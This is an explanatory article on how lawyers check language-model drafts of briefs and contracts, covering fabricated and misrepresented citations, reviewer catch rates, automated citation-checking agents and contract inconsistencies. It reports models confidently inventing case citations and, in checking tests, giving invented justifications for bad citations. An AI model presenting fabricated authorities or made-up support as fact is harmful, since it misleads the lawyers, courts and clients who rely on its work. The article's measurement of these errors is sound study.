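# Expert Review of Language Model Output in Contract Drafting and Legal Work

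## How legal documents are checked, and what a language model changes

In legal work, expert review of language model output means that a lawyer checks a contract, court paper or research note that a language model has drafted. A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it; ChatGPT is the best-known product built around one. Professional rules hold the lawyer responsible for the result, regardless of who or what wrote the first draft. The safety of the practice depends on how many of the model's errors the lawyer finds.

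A brief is a written argument that a party files with a court to persuade the judge. A lawyer writes a memo to tell a colleague or client how the law stands on a question, including any points unfavorable to the client, and it usually stays inside the office. A contract records what the parties have promised each other and what happens if one of them fails to perform. Because it cites little or no case law, its typical faults differ from those in briefs and memos. They include a missing cap on liability and a cross-reference to a deleted clause.

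Briefs and memos depend on citations, which are references to legal authorities such as statutes or earlier decisions. Lawyers use them to "establish or support the propositions argued" (Boston College, *Reading Legal Citations*). For example, *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483, 495 (1954) refers to a 1954 Supreme Court decision that begins on page 483 of volume 347 of the United States Reports. The number 495 is the pincite, which LibreTexts' *Introduction to Citation* defines as the specific page where the reader can find the proposition. A reader with a law library can check the claim in a few minutes.

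The Claremont Colleges Library tells students that citations also demonstrate that the analysis "is the result of careful research". They were reasonably good evidence of this when the ordinary way to produce a citation was to find the case.

### The people who check a draft

In a large firm, a junior lawyer researches and drafts the brief. A cite-checker, often a paralegal or another junior, opens each cited authority, checks the brief's names, page numbers and quotations against it, and looks the case up in a citator, a database that shows whether later courts have reversed or overruled it. A supervising partner then reads the brief for argument and strategy, perhaps without reopening every case. A lawyer who practises alone does all of these steps.

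In *Adopt a Consistent Cite-Checking Approach* (2014), the International Municipal Lawyers Association warned its members that judges' law clerks and opposing counsel routinely check the citations in a filed brief, and enjoy finding a cited case that was reversed on appeal. Sheppard's *Writing for the Court* (2018) also lists verifying the parties' citations among a clerk's common tasks, but cautions that each judge decides what the clerks do, so this final check is customary but not guaranteed.

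Judges' offices can make these errors too. In 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, blamed an intern's use of generative AI for errors in a court opinion and banned such tools from chambers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, lets his staff use AI tools but requires them to check everything the tools generate against Westlaw or Lexis, the two main legal databases.

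Contracts go through fewer checks. The other side's lawyers read the draft closely and return a redline, a version that shows every change they propose, but they have little reason to point out a mistake that favours their client. No judge sees the contract unless a dispute over it reaches court, possibly years later.

All these habits developed in response to human error. People transpose digits, overlook an appeal or overstate a holding (the point a court decided). They seldom invent a case, so a hurried reviewer could reasonably assume that a citation in proper form referred to a real one.

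### How a language model drafts, and why it invents authorities

A language model writes text one piece at a time, where each piece is a word or part of a word. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts the next piece well across a vast body of writing. To produce a draft, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, and software picks one of the likelier pieces and adds it to the text. This repeats until the draft is complete.

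This procedure easily produces text that looks like a legal citation, because citations follow a rigid pattern of two names, a volume, a reporter, a page, a court and a year, and the training text contains enormous numbers of them. For a famous case, the correct digits follow the name so often that they are by far the most likely continuation. For an obscure trial court ruling, many continuations are about equally likely, and no step in the cycle checks whether the finished string matches a real decision. The model can therefore produce a fabricated citation, which refers to an authority that does not exist. Researchers use the broader word hallucination for any content that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by its cited source. The word also covers misrepresentation, where the case is real but does not support what the draft claims.

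LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, a review of the academic studies, describes conditions that make errors more likely. Models do worst on lower courts and local law, where training text is scarce. They also tend to accept the premise of a question, so a lawyer who asks for cases supporting a mistaken proposition may well get some. The law also changes after training ends. One OpenAI model, with training data that stopped in May 2024, applied the Chevron doctrine (a rule that courts defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes) in a law school exam, although the Supreme Court had overruled it that June.

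*Large Legal Fictions*, a Stanford study that LLRX summarises, found no correlation between the confidence a model expressed and its accuracy, so reviewers cannot rely on tone to find errors. Training on human ratings may push models towards overconfidence, since raters prefer definite answers to honest doubt. A supervisor checking a nervous junior lawyer's memo can often start with the passages where the writer sounds unsure, but a model's draft may read equally smoothly throughout.

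Retrieval-augmented generation is the main engineering remedy for invented cases. The software searches a database of real documents for passages relevant to the lawyer's question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer from those passages, usually with links. This makes invented cases rarer, but the search can return a decision from the wrong state or one that a later court has overruled, and the model can still misstate what a real case decided. A reviewer can catch an invented case by looking it up, but has to read a real case to check whether the model has described it correctly.

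The gain has been measured mainly on old products. In the 2023 tests reported in *Large Legal Fictions*, general-purpose models hallucinated on 58% to 88% of legal questions. A second Stanford study, *Hallucination-Free?*, tested retrieval tools in May 2024 and found rates of 17% for Lexis+ AI and 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, against 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. Those rates count mischaracterised cases as well as fabricated ones. By July 2025 the difference between product types had narrowed. In tests by the evaluation company Vals AI, ChatGPT with web search answered 80% of research questions accurately, specialist legal tools 78% to 81%, and a baseline group of lawyers 69%. These percentages are not a reliable guide to today's models, which are several generations newer. Newer models do not necessarily hallucinate less, either. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026),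 a study of New York's court rules on AI, cites a 2026 benchmark in which hallucination rates did not fall steadily from one model generation to the next.

### How many lawyers and judges use these tools

Surveys published in 2026 put the share of lawyers using AI anywhere from about half to nearly all, largely because the questions and respondents differed. Mach (2026), in *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022*, reported that just over half of that graduating class regularly used AI at work. *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (State Bar of Texas, 2026) put use at 62%, up from 30% two years before. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) drew on responses from more than 700 lawyers. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* gave the highest figure, 94% of 543 British legal professionals, though LexisNexis sells such tools.

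How often lawyers use AI is a better indicator of the load on reviewers. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of law firm attorneys used AI at least weekly, and the share using it three or more times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year. Research and document creation were among the top uses. Which tools lawyers use matters more for checking. In the Texas survey, 63% of lawyers who use AI use ChatGPT, and only 30% use Westlaw's CoCounsel, the most popular tool built for law.

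The legal software company 8am (2026) found that 69% of legal professionals used general-purpose AI for work but only 46% of firms had adopted it, so some supervisors are presumably reviewing model-drafted text without knowing it. Full deployment of generative AI is rarer. *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (Blake, 2026) puts it at 28% of American firms with 20 or more lawyers, up from 11%, and 56% of those with at least 150. Of those largest firms, 95% have clear policies on AI in client matters, compared with 26% of solo practitioners, who have no colleague to catch a mistake.

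All of that evidence is self-reported. Court filings provide a rough outside check. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share that detection software flagged as containing AI-generated text rose from roughly 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Detectors make mistakes, and some of those complaints came from people without a lawyer, but the upward trend is hard to dispute.

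*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on judges' use of AI. It surveyed a random sample of 502 judges, drawn from 1,738 federal judges, in December 2025. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60% had used an AI tool in judicial work, 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had. The most common use was legal research. The response rate was only 22.3%, so the judges most interested in AI, or most annoyed by it, may be over-represented. Nearly half (45.5%) said court administrators had not provided any AI training. Judges' use of AI has also climbed in Brazil, where only 5.5% of them systematically disclose it, according to *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026).

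### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when it is wrong. For example, a lawyer might read a fluent paragraph, see a false citation in proper form, and move on without checking it. Lawyers could avoid this by refusing to use the output at all, but then the tool would save them no time.

Researchers who study people working with machines call the target appropriate reliance: accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. They separate reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A lawyer can distrust a tool thoroughly and still file what it wrote at five minutes to midnight. Williams argues that the duties courts and bar associations now impose, to understand the tool, verify in proportion to the task and review before filing, amount to a demand for appropriate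 reliance, and that two rates measure it for any given tool and task:

- how often the reviewer accepts correct output;
- how often the reviewer catches incorrect output.

Either rate alone is misleading, because a reviewer who approves everything scores 100% on the first and zero on the second, and one who rejects everything scores the reverse. Williams considers the second rate, called the catch rate or recall, the critical one. The first still matters. Suppose 30 of 1,000 citations are faulty, and a reviewer catches 27 of those but also wrongly rejects 5% of the 970 good ones. The reviewer has then flagged about 76 citations, and only about a third of them are faulty. This share is the reviewer's precision. A lawyer who sees two false alarms for every real fault will probably start to skim.

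Some errors escape both measures. Williams separates errors of commission, which appear in the text and can be checked there, from errors of omission, such as a controlling case that the draft never mentions. To find an omission, the reviewer has to redo the research that the tool was meant to save, because nothing in the draft indicates what is missing.

### What one reviewer leaves behind, and what a second adds

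Even a reviewer with a good catch rate can miss bad citations in a sizable share of briefs. Suppose a brief has 40 citations, each with a 3% chance of being faulty, and the reviewer catches 90% of faults. (These numbers are illustrative; later sections cover measured ones.) The chance that a given citation is faulty and gets past the reviewer is 0.03 × 0.10, or 0.3%. The chance that all 40 are free of uncaught faults is 0.997^40, or about 0.887, so roughly 11% of such briefs go out with at least one bad citation.

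If a second reviewer also catches 90% of errors, independently of the first, the chance that a citation has an error both miss falls to 0.03 × 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.03%, and the share of defective briefs falls to about 1%. A single reviewer would have to catch 99% of errors to do as well.

| Review | Chance that a citation is an uncaught fault | Briefs with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 70% |
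| One reviewer, 90% catch rate | 0.3% | 11% |
| Two reviewers, fully independent | 0.03% | 1% |
| Two reviewers who find the same faults hard | 0.13% | 5% |
| Two reviewers, the second repeating the first's misses | 0.3% | 11% |

The calculation assumes that faults are spread randomly across briefs. If they cluster, for example because one careless chatbot session produced six of them, fewer briefs are affected and each has more faults. The result also describes a large number of briefs and can't be used to judge any single one. Williams would go further, doubting that a judgment about one generated document applies to the next.

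The results depend most on the assumption that the reviewers' errors are independent, which is hard to satisfy. The fourth row of the table shows how it can fail even when the reviewers never speak to each other. In that row, four-fifths of faults are easy, and each reviewer catches 99% of them. The rest are subtle misreadings of real cases, and each reviewer catches 54% of those. Each reviewer still catches 90% of faults overall, but most of the faults the first one misses are now subtle ones, which the second is likely to miss as well. The share of defective briefs is therefore about 5%.

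Reviewers who share a tool are more likely to make the same mistake. If the first reviewer asks a research assistant program whether a case supports the point and gets a wrong summary, a second reviewer who asks the same program will probably get the same wrong summary. The file then shows two approvals, but both rest on a single reading of the case, done by the program rather than a person.

Trust between colleagues weakens checking in a similar way, even without software. A partner who sees that an associate has checked the citations reads only for style, and the associate checks a little faster because a partner will read the brief. To add a second check, the partner has to open the cases. Merely confirming that the associate has ticked all 40 boxes leaves the figure at 11%.

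## Errors in model-drafted court papers, and how well software finds them

To check a citation fully, a lawyer must confirm that the case exists, that its name and number belong together, that the quotation is accurate and on the cited page, and that the court decided what the brief claims. A model's draft can fail any of these checks. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026) sorted the errors in real court filings into five corresponding types, then planted such errors in old briefs and measured how many software could find.

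### Five ways a citation can be wrong

The clearest error is a fabricated citation. In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a Nevada federal case, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a case that does not exist.

A case name mismatch pairs the name of one case with the reference for another. The plaintiff's attorney in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* cited a Pennsylvania decision, *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, under the Westlaw number 2019 WL 1396975, which belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a federal decision from New York. A hurried checker who looks up the number and finds a real case could easily miss the error.

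A misquotation is quoted text that does not appear in the cited decision. In *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software*, the plaintiff attributed a line about courts' "inherent power to police themselves" to the Supreme Court's decision in *Chambers v. NASCO*, which does not contain that line. Invented quotations can sound right even to a lawyer who knows the case. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces one from a filing that cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly but quoted it as calling the duty to supervise "nondelegable". The opinion has no such sentence, although the sentence would fit the principles that the *Zubulake* decisions discuss.

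A wrong pincite sends the reader to the right case but the wrong page. Liu and colleagues' court example of this error is actually a missing pincite. In *SASC v. School Supply Connection*, an Ohio judge warned that the court would disregard case citations without pincites. Liu and colleagues did find wrong pincites in briefs written before ChatGPT existed. One brief, in *Gametek v. Zynga*, cited page 67 of the Supreme Court's *Benson* decision when the correct page was 68.

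Misrepresentation is the error most likely to change the outcome of a case. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, the defendant's attorney told a Pennsylvania federal court that *Blackwell v. Eskin* requires a plaintiff to show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. *Blackwell* is a real case and the citation was correct, but the decision does not address that point.

The legal publisher Lexis has a similar list, which omits only the wrong pincite. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Lexis plans to label suspect citations in court opinions as a fictional citation, a fictional name on a real citation, a fictional quote or a fictional holding. Misrepresentation is also common. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of the 2,203 court matters in one public tracker involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for.

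The types differ a good deal in how much work they take to verify. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, explain that a database lookup exposes non-existent cases and mismatched names, while the other errors require the text of the opinion. From easiest to hardest, the order is roughly this:

1. For a non-existent citation, look up the reference.
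2. For a mismatched name, look up the reference and compare the names.
3. For a misquotation, search the opinion for the quoted words.
4. For a wrong pincite, find the passage in a copy with official page numbers.
5. For a misrepresentation, read the opinion and judge whether it supports the claim.

This order suits a lawyer with a Westlaw subscription. Software that can only use free copies of opinions often has more trouble with pincites than with misrepresentations, because many free copies have no page numbers.

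Even a simple search for a case in a legal database has failed to expose a fake at least once. When a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, the published order included a copy of one of the fake cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. According to the UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both initially loaded the text of the fake case, with links to other fake cases inside it. They removed it within a few days.

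### Errors of omission

A draft can pass all five checks and still give the court the wrong law by leaving out a controlling authority. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a test of legal research tools. Lexis+ AI answered a question by applying the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. *Casey* exists and did set that standard, but the answer left out *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, in which the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022.

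A citator would catch this, but it helps less when the missing authority, such as a recent ruling from the same court on similar facts, has no connection to anything in the draft. The free databases that automated checkers rely on also lack the citator's information. Liu and colleagues point out that CourtListener, a large collection run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, does not show whether a precedent is still good law.

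Models working from memory are very bad at telling a reviewer which authorities are missing. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) took 1,000 American court opinions, gave 21 models a legal question and some of the authorities the court had cited, and asked for the rest. The best score was 6.35 out of 100. The scoring is strict, since a model gets no credit for a suitable case that the court had not cited, and the newest models tested date from 2025. More worryingly, for 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of low-scoring answers in the recall tasks named a specific case instead of admitting uncertainty. Instructions to abstain when unsure reduced the confident inventions but did not produce more correct citations.

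Search results should help a model unless the right case is missing from them. Demir tested that situation with newer models on CaseHOLD, a set of passages from court opinions that each cite a case. The description of the cited case's holding is blanked out, and the model chooses from five candidates. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 of the 5,314 items replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Six text-generating models still picked a holding in many of those 1,670 items, from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for GPT-4o-mini, by far the oldest of the six. All six ran at low reasoning settings or none, so a model allowed to reason longer might choose "none of these" more often.

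The most cautious system in that test was Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each option and writes no text. It picked a wrong holding in 30% of the items, but it also rejected the correct holding in 26% of the items that had one, while every text-generating model did so in fewer than 8%. A model that cannot find the controlling case will often substitute a similar one. The draft then contains a misrepresentation, which the reviewer can at least see, as well as an omission.

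### How often models produce false citations

Liu and colleagues measured the rate of fabrication directly. They used court filings that contained AI errors to reconstruct 92 prompts that would produce similar documents, and gave the prompts to eight models. Each model had been the free default in ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The models produced more than 8,000 citations, which the researchers checked against CourtListener and Westlaw.

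About 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, and then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, which came out in November 2025. The increase is statistically significant (p = 0.001).

These figures are a lower bound, because they count only non-existent cases and mismatched names. A real case counted as correct even if the model described it wrongly. However, the prompts came from filings that already contained errors, which may make them harder than ordinary work. The free default is also not the best model a lawyer could use, and all eight models are now old.

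The rate per citation also understates the work for reviewers, because newer models put more citations in each document. If 6.57% of citations are false and the errors are independent, a document with ten citations has a 49% chance of containing at least one false citation, and a document with twenty has a 74% chance.

The cases that models cite have also become more obscure. Other courts had cited the typical case in a GPT-3.5 document more than 500 times, but the median for one GPT-4o release was 105. Many reviewers will recognise a landmark case and know roughly what it decided. A little-known trial court order may be available only on Westlaw or Lexis, so a failed search on a free site does not prove that a model invented it. The reviewer may also have to read the whole order to see whether the draft describes it fairly. Less familiar cases can support a better argument, which is a reason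 not to limit the model to famous ones.

Cheaper drafting may also lead to more filings. Liu and colleagues compare this to the Jevons paradox, in which demand for a resource rises when it becomes cheaper to use. When filers do not check their citations, that work falls to opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges.

Magesh and colleagues found that the specialist research tools of 2024 hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, counting an answer as a hallucination if any part of it was false. These rates are not comparable with GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%, which is per citation. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the more than 200 legal questions in that test accurately, and Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately. In one answer, the Westlaw tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

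LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* advises caution because the study covers neither Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor the version of Westlaw's CoCounsel released that August. The evidence on newer products is thinner. In a Princeton thesis, *Fact or Fiction?*, Ma (2025) examined real answers from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and found that the tool had improved but still hallucinated. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* describes *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. Demir reports that in October 2026 another federal court dealt with filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

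Such cases show that the newer products can still fail, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many briefs people wrote with these tools' help and, as UNC Law Library observes, the public sees only the errors that somebody caught and a court reported.

### How an automated checker works

Models check citations much better than they supply them, which is one reason to expect software to help. In *LegalCiteBench*, the models that scored below 7 at naming authorities scored between 40 and 96 at judging a citation or case they were given. They judged from memory, whereas Liu and colleagues gave their checker access to real opinions.

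Their system is an agent: a language model that can use search tools repeatedly and choose its next action after seeing each result. Given an excerpt from a brief, it proceeds as follows:

1. The model lists every citation in the excerpt, with any quotation and any legal claim attached to it, and marks each item "pending".
2. It looks up each reference in CourtListener and compares the name it gets back with the name in the brief.
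3. If the lookup fails, it searches CourtListener by case name, and then the open web.
4. When it finds the opinion, it downloads the text and searches for short, distinctive pieces of the quotation.
5. If the text has page markers, it compares the page of the match with the pincite.
6. It reads the relevant passages to judge whether the opinion supports the brief's claim.
7. It returns a list of the pieces of text that it considers false.

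After every action, the model rewrites its record of what it has confirmed, rejected or left open. It then chooses the action that it estimates will reduce its remaining uncertainty the most. This rule comes from Bayesian optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics that has a formula for the expected gain in information, but the prompt only includes an instruction to estimate the gain. The model can take at most 30 steps per excerpt.

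In one run, the agent checked a brief that cited *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, and CourtListener returned "not found". A simpler program would have reported a fabrication, but the agent ran a fallback web search and found a federal court document that cited the same case under the same number. It marked the citation as correct.

### What the checker catches and misses

For the test, Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 excerpts. A thousand come from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was common, and the researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 are statements by language models about what a case decided. The researchers checked these by hand on Westlaw and found only 42 correct. About one in four of the benchmark's citations (1,107 of 4,499) contain an error.

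The researchers held back 390 excerpts for testing. The table shows the catch rates of three of the systems they tested. Two use the procedure above, and the third is Claude Code, a commercial agent from Anthropic, running on the Opus 4.8 model with its own procedure and similar tools.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
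| Case name mismatch | 100% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresentation | 83.2% | 60.3% | 66.4% |
| Wrong pincite | 52.8% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| **All errors (recall)** | **84.4%** | **66.9%** | **62.8%** |
| **Precision** | **40.8%** | **16.9%** | **76.1%** |
| **F1** | **55.0%** | **27.0%** | **68.8%** |

F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either of them is low. Solving for precision gives P = F1 × R/(2R − F1). For GPT-5 this is 0.550 × 0.844/(1.688 − 0.550), or about 41%, which matches the reported figure and means that roughly three of every five alarms were false.

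Scoring is per piece of flagged text, not per citation or excerpt. The flagged text may be a reference, a quotation or a sentence stating a holding. A flag counts as correct if it contains the planted error or lies within it. The catch rates for each error type are consistent with a test set of 314 errors, of which GPT-5 found 265. At 41% precision, it must also have raised about 385 false alarms, roughly one per excerpt.

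GPT-5 and Claude Code suit different reviewers. GPT-5 found more errors of every type, but three out of four of Claude Code's flags were correct. Claude Code's higher F1 score does not make it the better safety check, because F1 gives a missed fabrication no more weight than a false flag that causes a needless lookup.

GPT-5 did much worse without tools, finding only 58.2% of the errors. But searching with tools was slow. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, even though the median excerpt has just two citations. It reached the 30-step limit in 29.5% of excerpts, and about 37% of its misses occurred because it ran out of steps. It also wasted steps by repeating an identical citation lookup in about 40% of excerpts. At this pace, checking the longest brief the researchers collected, which has 193 pages and over 1,000 citations, would take thousands of steps.

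Some of the scores probably overstate the software's ability. To make non-existent citations, the researchers used series of law reports that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". Fabricated citations in real filings more often name a genuine series. The test's citations with mismatched case names do too, so GPT-5's perfect score on those is more reassuring. In other ways, the test seems harder than practice. Each planted misquotation replaces a word or two with synonyms, which should be harder to spot than a wholly invented sentence. Some apparent false alarms were also real errors by human authors. The agent found more than ten typing mistakes in the original briefs, including "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. The researchers corrected the answer key for those, but they audited the alarms in only three of the five categories.

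The results also changed as the researchers revised the work. In Liu and colleagues' May 2026 draft, the GPT-5 agent caught 18.2% of wrong pincites, compared with 52.8% in the later version. Its F1 was higher in the draft, at 60.5%. By the formula above, the agent's precision in the draft was about 48%, so the gain in recall came with more false alarms. A firm buying a commercial checker should therefore ask for the catch rate and false alarm rate of the exact version on sale, for each type of error.

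### Closed databases, or poor judgment?

Liu and colleagues attribute much of the checker's difficulty to missing data. About one in ten of the citations in their briefs had no match on CourtListener, mostly because they use Westlaw or Lexis numbers. The test set included 132 such citations, all correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as false, GPT-5 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) states more generally in its subtitle that a database's coverage determines the hallucination rate researchers report.

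When an agent did find an opinion, the copy had no usable text or no page numbers about a fifth of the time. The official page numbers come from commercial publishers. American court opinions are in the public domain, but the federal courts' system charges by the page, and a search on a commercial database can cost up to $100. In Canada, the free database CanLII covers all jurisdictions, and a tribunal there has observed that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search". However, CanLII does not allow automated agents to use it.

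Open databases would clearly reduce false alarms about obscure cases. They would not fix everything, as Verma's experiment shows, because it removes the problem of access. Verma gave each model a paragraph from a court opinion or a brief, marked one citation, and supplied the text of the cited page. The model only had to say whether the page supported the claim. Some citations were genuine, and Verma had altered others in one of three ways:

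- replacing the case with an unrelated one;
- replacing it with another case from the same document;
- changing only the page number.

The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. They caught 74% to 93% of the cases from the same document, which Verma could test only in court opinions. When only the page had changed, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Even when given the right page of text, GPT-5 caught 55.5% of the wrong pages in opinions, close to the 52.8% it caught in LePhantomCite, where it had to find the text itself. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the models' judgment evidently limits their performance, as does the data available to them.

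The models tended to accept a cited page because it was on the right topic. In one example, a brief cited a decision about Donald Trump's Atlantic City casino for the rule that a court must read statements in context. Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, where the court describes competition between casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and falsely reported that the page "explicitly says" something about context. About two-thirds of the missed errors that Verma examined came with a similar invented justification. A lawyer who read only the explanation would become more confident in a bad citation.

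Some of the altered citations may by chance still have supported the claim, since legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time, so the true catch rates could be somewhat higher. Newer models may also do better, although the trend in Verma's results is uneven. Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer wrong pages than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 but raised far fewer false alarms.

Software is no more dependable at judging a whole piece of legal writing. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested models on the entrance exam for Poland's public procurement tribunal and had other models grade the answers. These grades often differed from the official examiners' grades.

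### What false alarms cost when errors are rare

LePhantomCite contains far more errors than most briefs would. About a quarter of its citations are wrong, whereas GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57%, and a draft that a lawyer has already corrected should contain fewer still. A checker's precision falls as errors become rarer, even if the checker does not change. If the 390 test excerpts had contained a tenth as many errors, GPT-5 would have found about 26 of them and still raised about 385 false alarms, so its precision would have dropped from 41% to about 6%.

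A more careful calculation requires the share of correct citations that a checker wrongly flags. Verma reports this share, but Liu and colleagues, who score pieces of text, do not. If a share π of citations is faulty, a checker with catch rate R and false alarm rate F has a precision of πR/(πR + (1 − π)F). The table applies this formula to two of the models Verma tested on briefs. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 82.0% of wrong pages and wrongly flagged 14.4% of good citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 54.0% and wrongly flagged 5.4%.

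| Faulty citations per 1,000 | GPT-5.4: errors found / false alarms | Precision | Opus 4.6: errors found / false alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 205 / 108 | 65% | 135 / 41 | 77% |
| 100 | 82 / 130 | 39% | 54 / 49 | 53% |
| 30 | 25 / 140 | 15% | 16 / 52 | 24% |
| 10 | 8 / 143 | 5% | 5 / 53 | 9% |

The calculation assumes that every fault is as hard to find as a wrong page. Real drafts also contain fabricated cases, which are easier to find, but including them would barely change the precision. Even if GPT-5.4 caught all 30 faults in 1,000 citations, its precision would be only 18%, because most of its flags would be on the 970 good citations.

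For a brief with 40 citations and a 3% fault rate, the GPT-5.4 checker would raise six or seven flags, of which about one would be real. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to resolve each flag (an illustrative figure), that takes a little over an hour, compared with nearly seven hours to check all 40 citations at the same speed. Given this saving, a precision of 15% is not a reason to reject the tool. The greater danger is the faulty citations it misses. If the lawyer resolves every flag correctly but checks nothing else, about a fifth of such briefs would still contain at least one faulty citation.

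A stricter checker misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms. Verma rewrote the prompt to require the model to look for the quoted words and for support on the exact page cited. GPT-5.4's catch rate on briefs rose from 82% to 89%, and its false alarm rate rose from 14.4% to 21.1%. In 1,000 citations with 30 errors, the stricter prompt would find two more errors and raise 65 more false alarms.

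Another option is to combine different kinds of model. In an experiment, Demir accepted a text-generating model's answer only when a decision model agreed with it, which halved the number of wrong citations but left a person to review the disputed items. Demir scores such arrangements by weighting each wrong citation k times as heavily as an unnecessary review, but knows of no empirical estimate of k for legal research.

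For Verma's stricter prompt, the break-even value of k is about 31. If each flag takes ten minutes to check, the prompt is worth using when a lawyer would spend about five hours to avoid one more faulty citation. Most lawyers would spend that long to avoid misrepresenting a precedent at the centre of the argument, but very few would do so for a page number that is off by one.

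## Contract drafting tools and the review steps built around them

Software can compare a citation with the published decision, but no outside text shows what a particular contract should contain. The right terms depend on the deal, the risks the client will accept and the law that governs the agreement. Many faulty clauses are never discovered, because nobody routinely tests a contract after the parties sign it.

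### What goes wrong in a contract

Some contracts lack a term that one of the parties needs. *Humans Hallucinate Too. 60% of SEC-Filed Contracts Contain Errors*, a study by Spellbook, which sells contract software, gives two examples. One loan agreement charged a higher interest rate after default without stating the rate. A medical-products company sold two series of notes, a form of debt, and set out the interest terms twice for one series but omitted them for the other, which was worth about $1 billion.

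A careful reader can find gaps like these because the surrounding text points to something missing, but nothing in the text points to a protection that nobody thought of. Bloomberg Law's *AI's Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters' Radar* (2026) reports that more than 670 technology agreements signed since the start of 2023 rarely address the risks of AI. A model that imitates existing contracts will presumably leave those risks out too.

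Other omissions show up only when someone compares several documents. In *Artificial Incompetence?*, Snell asked ChatGPT to help various fictional clients negotiate a commercial lease. It recommended renegotiation less often, and to a smaller extent, for individuals than for companies and nonprofits. A lawyer who reads only the advice to one individual cannot see this pattern.

Contracts also contradict themselves. One purchase agreement in Spellbook's study sent every dispute to the Texas courts in one place and to binding arbitration in another. A mining company's loan agreement gave the borrowing limit as $1,560,000 in words and $1,750,000 in figures.

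Language models make contradictions in contracts more likely because they make clauses so easy to add. In Harris Sliwoski's *AI Didn't Replace Lawyers. It Gave Us the 48-Page Contract*, a lawyer at the firm describes reading well over a hundred contracts in a year that people had drafted or heavily revised with AI. Many were so inconsistent that the lawyer could not tell what they meant. Before generative AI, the lawyer saw perhaps one such contract a year. These figures don't give an error rate, because the lawyer usually inferred the use of AI from the style, and law firms see a lot of contracts that are already causing trouble. But the explanation is plausible, since a contract with 20 clauses has 190 pairs of clauses that could conflict, and one with 100 has 4,950.

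The same lawyer once tried to answer a basic question about a 48-page contract for a deal that needed five to seven pages. The answer ran through six provisions, including an exception, a clause that seemed to undo the exception, and a definition in an unrelated section. The lawyer went round the chain several times and still could not tell what the contract required. (Nobody on the lawyer's side knew how much of it a model had written.)

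Definitions and cross-references break when someone edits one part of a contract without updating the rest. If a new section moves the liability cap from 9.2 to 9.3, every reference to 9.2 points to the wrong clause. A wrong date can do more damage. Under the terms of one technology company's notes, interest began on the day the notes matured, thirty years after issue, so on a literal reading they paid no interest.

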